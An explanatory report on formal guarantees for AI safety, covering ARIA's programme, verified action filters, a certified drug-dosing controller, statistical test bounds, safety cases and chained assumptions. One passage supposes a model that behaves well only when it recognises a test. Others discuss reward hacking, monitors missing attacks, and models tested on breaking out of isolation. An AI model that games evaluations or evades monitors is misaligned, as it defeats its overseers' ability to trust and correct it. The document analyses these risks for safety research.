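The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has a £59 million programme based on these ideas. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) set out a plan for people to build a "gatekeeper" with help from frontier AI. The gatekeeper would be a specialised AI that understands real-world consequences and so makes powerful models safe to use.

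The programme has since dropped that plan. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had stopped an £18 million project to develop the necessary machine learning because he expected frontier models to acquire many of the same abilities soon without it. The money went to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

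The first applications are in cybersecurity. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified components, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks them. The programme ends in 2027.

ARIA therefore now spends its money mainly on using AI to verify other systems, and less on proving that a powerful AI is safe. This goal is more tractable because a proof checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it. Dalrymple also expects proof checking to give a reward that is harder to hack than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. An AI could still propose a specification that is too weak, and Ammann expects that people will need to audit specifications and assumptions most carefully.

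### Verified components and action filters

Guarantees have the best record for small programs with exact specifications. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which testers attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter. Verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood the attacks. The proofs for these components still assume that the hardware behaves as described, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting its physical properties.

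A verified component can also limit a system that nobody can verify. An action filter checks each action a controller proposes and replaces any that would leave no safe way to continue. Suppose a neural network drives a car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second the car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, so the filter allows that speed only if the next 25 metres are clear. The car will then not hit a stationary obstacle, however badly the network drives. But on ice the car might brake at only 2 metres per second squared and need 100 metres, so the guarantee would fail.

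For more complicated dynamics, engineers use filters that solve a small optimisation problem at each step (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, *Vancomycert*, 2026). All such filters need a formula that defines which states are safe, and a safe action to fall back on. A chatbot can fall back on refusing to answer, but nobody has a formula that defines its safe states.

### A certified drug-dosing controller

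Sirman and colleagues built a neural network controller for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLU units. It takes a patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as input, and outputs the next dose. They proved that in their model of the body, the concentration never exceeds a limit L, however many doses the controller gives.

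Let k be the peak concentration that one unit of the drug produces. The proof requires the network's dose f(c) to satisfy

c + k · f(c) ≤ L

at every concentration c from 0 to L. Suppose L is 20 and the concentration is 14 when a dose is due. The new dose may then add at most 6 at its peak. If the interval between doses is long enough, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall from 14. The total therefore stays at or below 20 until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

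This condition is linear in c and f(c), so Marabou, a neural network verifier, can check it over the whole range of patient data. Rocq, a proof checker, handles the nonlinear curves of absorption and elimination and the induction over doses. Verifiers that track the network and the body together accumulate approximation errors at each step, so they cannot cover unlimited time.

A filter could provide the same guarantee without verifying the network. If a program cuts every proposed dose to at most (L − c)/k, the condition holds even for a network far too large for Marabou to verify.

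Either way, the theorem leaves a good deal unproved:

- **The body.** The model treats the body as one well-mixed volume, although more accurate models of vancomycin use several. It also assumes that patients swallow the drug. For severe infections, hospitals normally give vancomycin through a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it.
- **The individual patient.** Marabou checks one set of absorption, elimination and volume constants at a time. If the drug spreads through a volume 20% smaller than assumed, every dose raises the concentration by 25% more than the proof allows for.
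- **The measurements.** The controller knows the exact concentration whenever it chooses a dose.
- **Drug already in the blood.** The theorem's total counts only doses from the controller. Any drug present at the start affects the first dose and then drops out of the sum. The same induction would cover this drug if its concentration only fell from then on.
- **The software.** Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation between the programs could invalidate the proof.
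- **The treatment.** A controller that gave almost no drug would satisfy the theorem. Sirman and colleagues trained the network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats infections.

### What failure-free tests support

Most evidence about deployed systems comes from testing. If a system fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without a failure, one can reject, with 95% confidence, every p that makes this probability less than 5%. The largest remaining p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3.

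At 95% confidence, 3,000 trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most one in a thousand. Supporting a rate of one in a billion takes 3 billion trials, or 95 years at one trial per second. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without intervention, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. A million miles supports that conclusion with only 63% confidence, and reaching 95% would take 3 million miles without intervention.

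The independence of trials is easy to overestimate. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 prompts with 100 answers to each. If some prompts always cause a failure and the rest never do, the trials count as only 30, and the bound rises to 10%. Choosing a model by its test results also makes the bound less reliable. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail once in a thousand runs on average, about one will pass all 3,000 trials by luck.

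The trials must also resemble actual use. If every kind of situation is at most 100 times as common in deployment as in testing, the bound of one in a thousand becomes one in ten. If some situations never appear in testing, there is no bound. Dalrymple and colleagues note that deployment can itself change which situations arise, for example if people learn to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars. Users may also deliberately search for failures. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day.

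OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long-running tasks failed in new ways when employees tried it, and that existing evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. The new evaluations cover the failures that employees found, so they can still miss others.

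If a model misbehaves only when it believes it is in real use, and it recognises every test, even a billion clean trials are compatible with any failure rate in deployment. If 1% of tests fool it, 3,000 clean trials count as about 30, and the upper bound on its failure rate in deployment is about 10%. A developer can't make this correction without knowing what share of tests fool the model, which a clean record doesn't show.

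### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries and can combine proofs, tests and expert judgement.

Suppose a company wants to show that its coding agent will almost never delete customers' backups. It might prove that the access-control software denies the agent permission to delete them. In case the agent obtains somebody else's password, the company might add a monitor and test it in 3,000 staged attempts. It would also have to rely on its engineers' judgement to argue that the agent has no other route to the backups. If the engineers have overlooked a route, the agent could still delete the backups even if the proof and the tests are sound.

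Layers of protection help most when they fail independently. A second monitor that uses the same model as the first may miss the same attacks and so add little protection.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

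OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the evidence the company now uses. OpenAI evaluates its models' alignment and how reliably monitors can detect misbehaviour, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated environments. OpenAI states that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research.

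None of this evidence formally proves how a model will behave. Isolation software comes closest to being provable, as seL4 shows, but the evidence OpenAI describes for its isolation comes from attacks on it.

### The whole chain

Suppose researchers had a theorem for each of the five links from reward to behaviour, and each theorem's conclusion held with probability 0.99. The probability that at least one conclusion fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. All five therefore hold with probability at least 0.95, whether or not their failures are independent, if every theorem's assumptions are met.

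High confidence in each link is often easy to get. In Zhu and colleagues' bound for learned rewards, going from 99% to 99.99% confidence only raises the term log(1/δ) from 4.6 to 9.2. Doubts about the assumptions matter much more. If a developer is 90% sure of each link's assumptions, the failure probabilities add up to 5 × (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.55, and the combined guarantee drops from 0.95 to 0.45. At 80%, the sum exceeds 1 and no guarantee remains.

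For a large language model, every link has an assumption that nobody can yet check.

| Link | What a theorem can provide | Assumption nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | A point up to which optimisation will not lower the true reward | The angle between the proxy and the true reward is below a stated bound |
| Learned reward | A limit on the regret caused by errors in the fitted reward | People choose by the Bradley–Terry model, according to the true reward |
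| Optimised policy | A limit on the harm from errors in the reward, given a penalty | The errors stay small, or at least light-tailed, even on answers the reference policy almost never gives |
| Trained network | A limit on how far training falls short of the best policy | The network and its training behave like the simpler cases in the convergence proofs |
| Deployed system | A limit on failures in use, based on results in testing | No situation is more than a known number of times as common in use as in testing |

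Checking the assumptions about the proxy and the learned reward would require the true reward, which nobody has in full. A reward model's errors are hard to bound because there are too many possible answers to examine. A theory of how deep networks train might show whether the assumption about training holds, but no theory can predict what users will ask in the future.

Even if all these assumptions were true, 0.95 would be the probability that five separate statements all hold. It would be the probability of good behaviour only if the theorems together implied good behaviour, and current theorems often don't.

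Sirman and colleagues avoided most of the chain by checking the finished network, so their proof did not depend on how the network had learned. Their guarantee depends on the model of the patient and on a one-line specification. Language model developers can also skip the earlier links by testing the finished system, but they then rely entirely on the tests resembling actual use.
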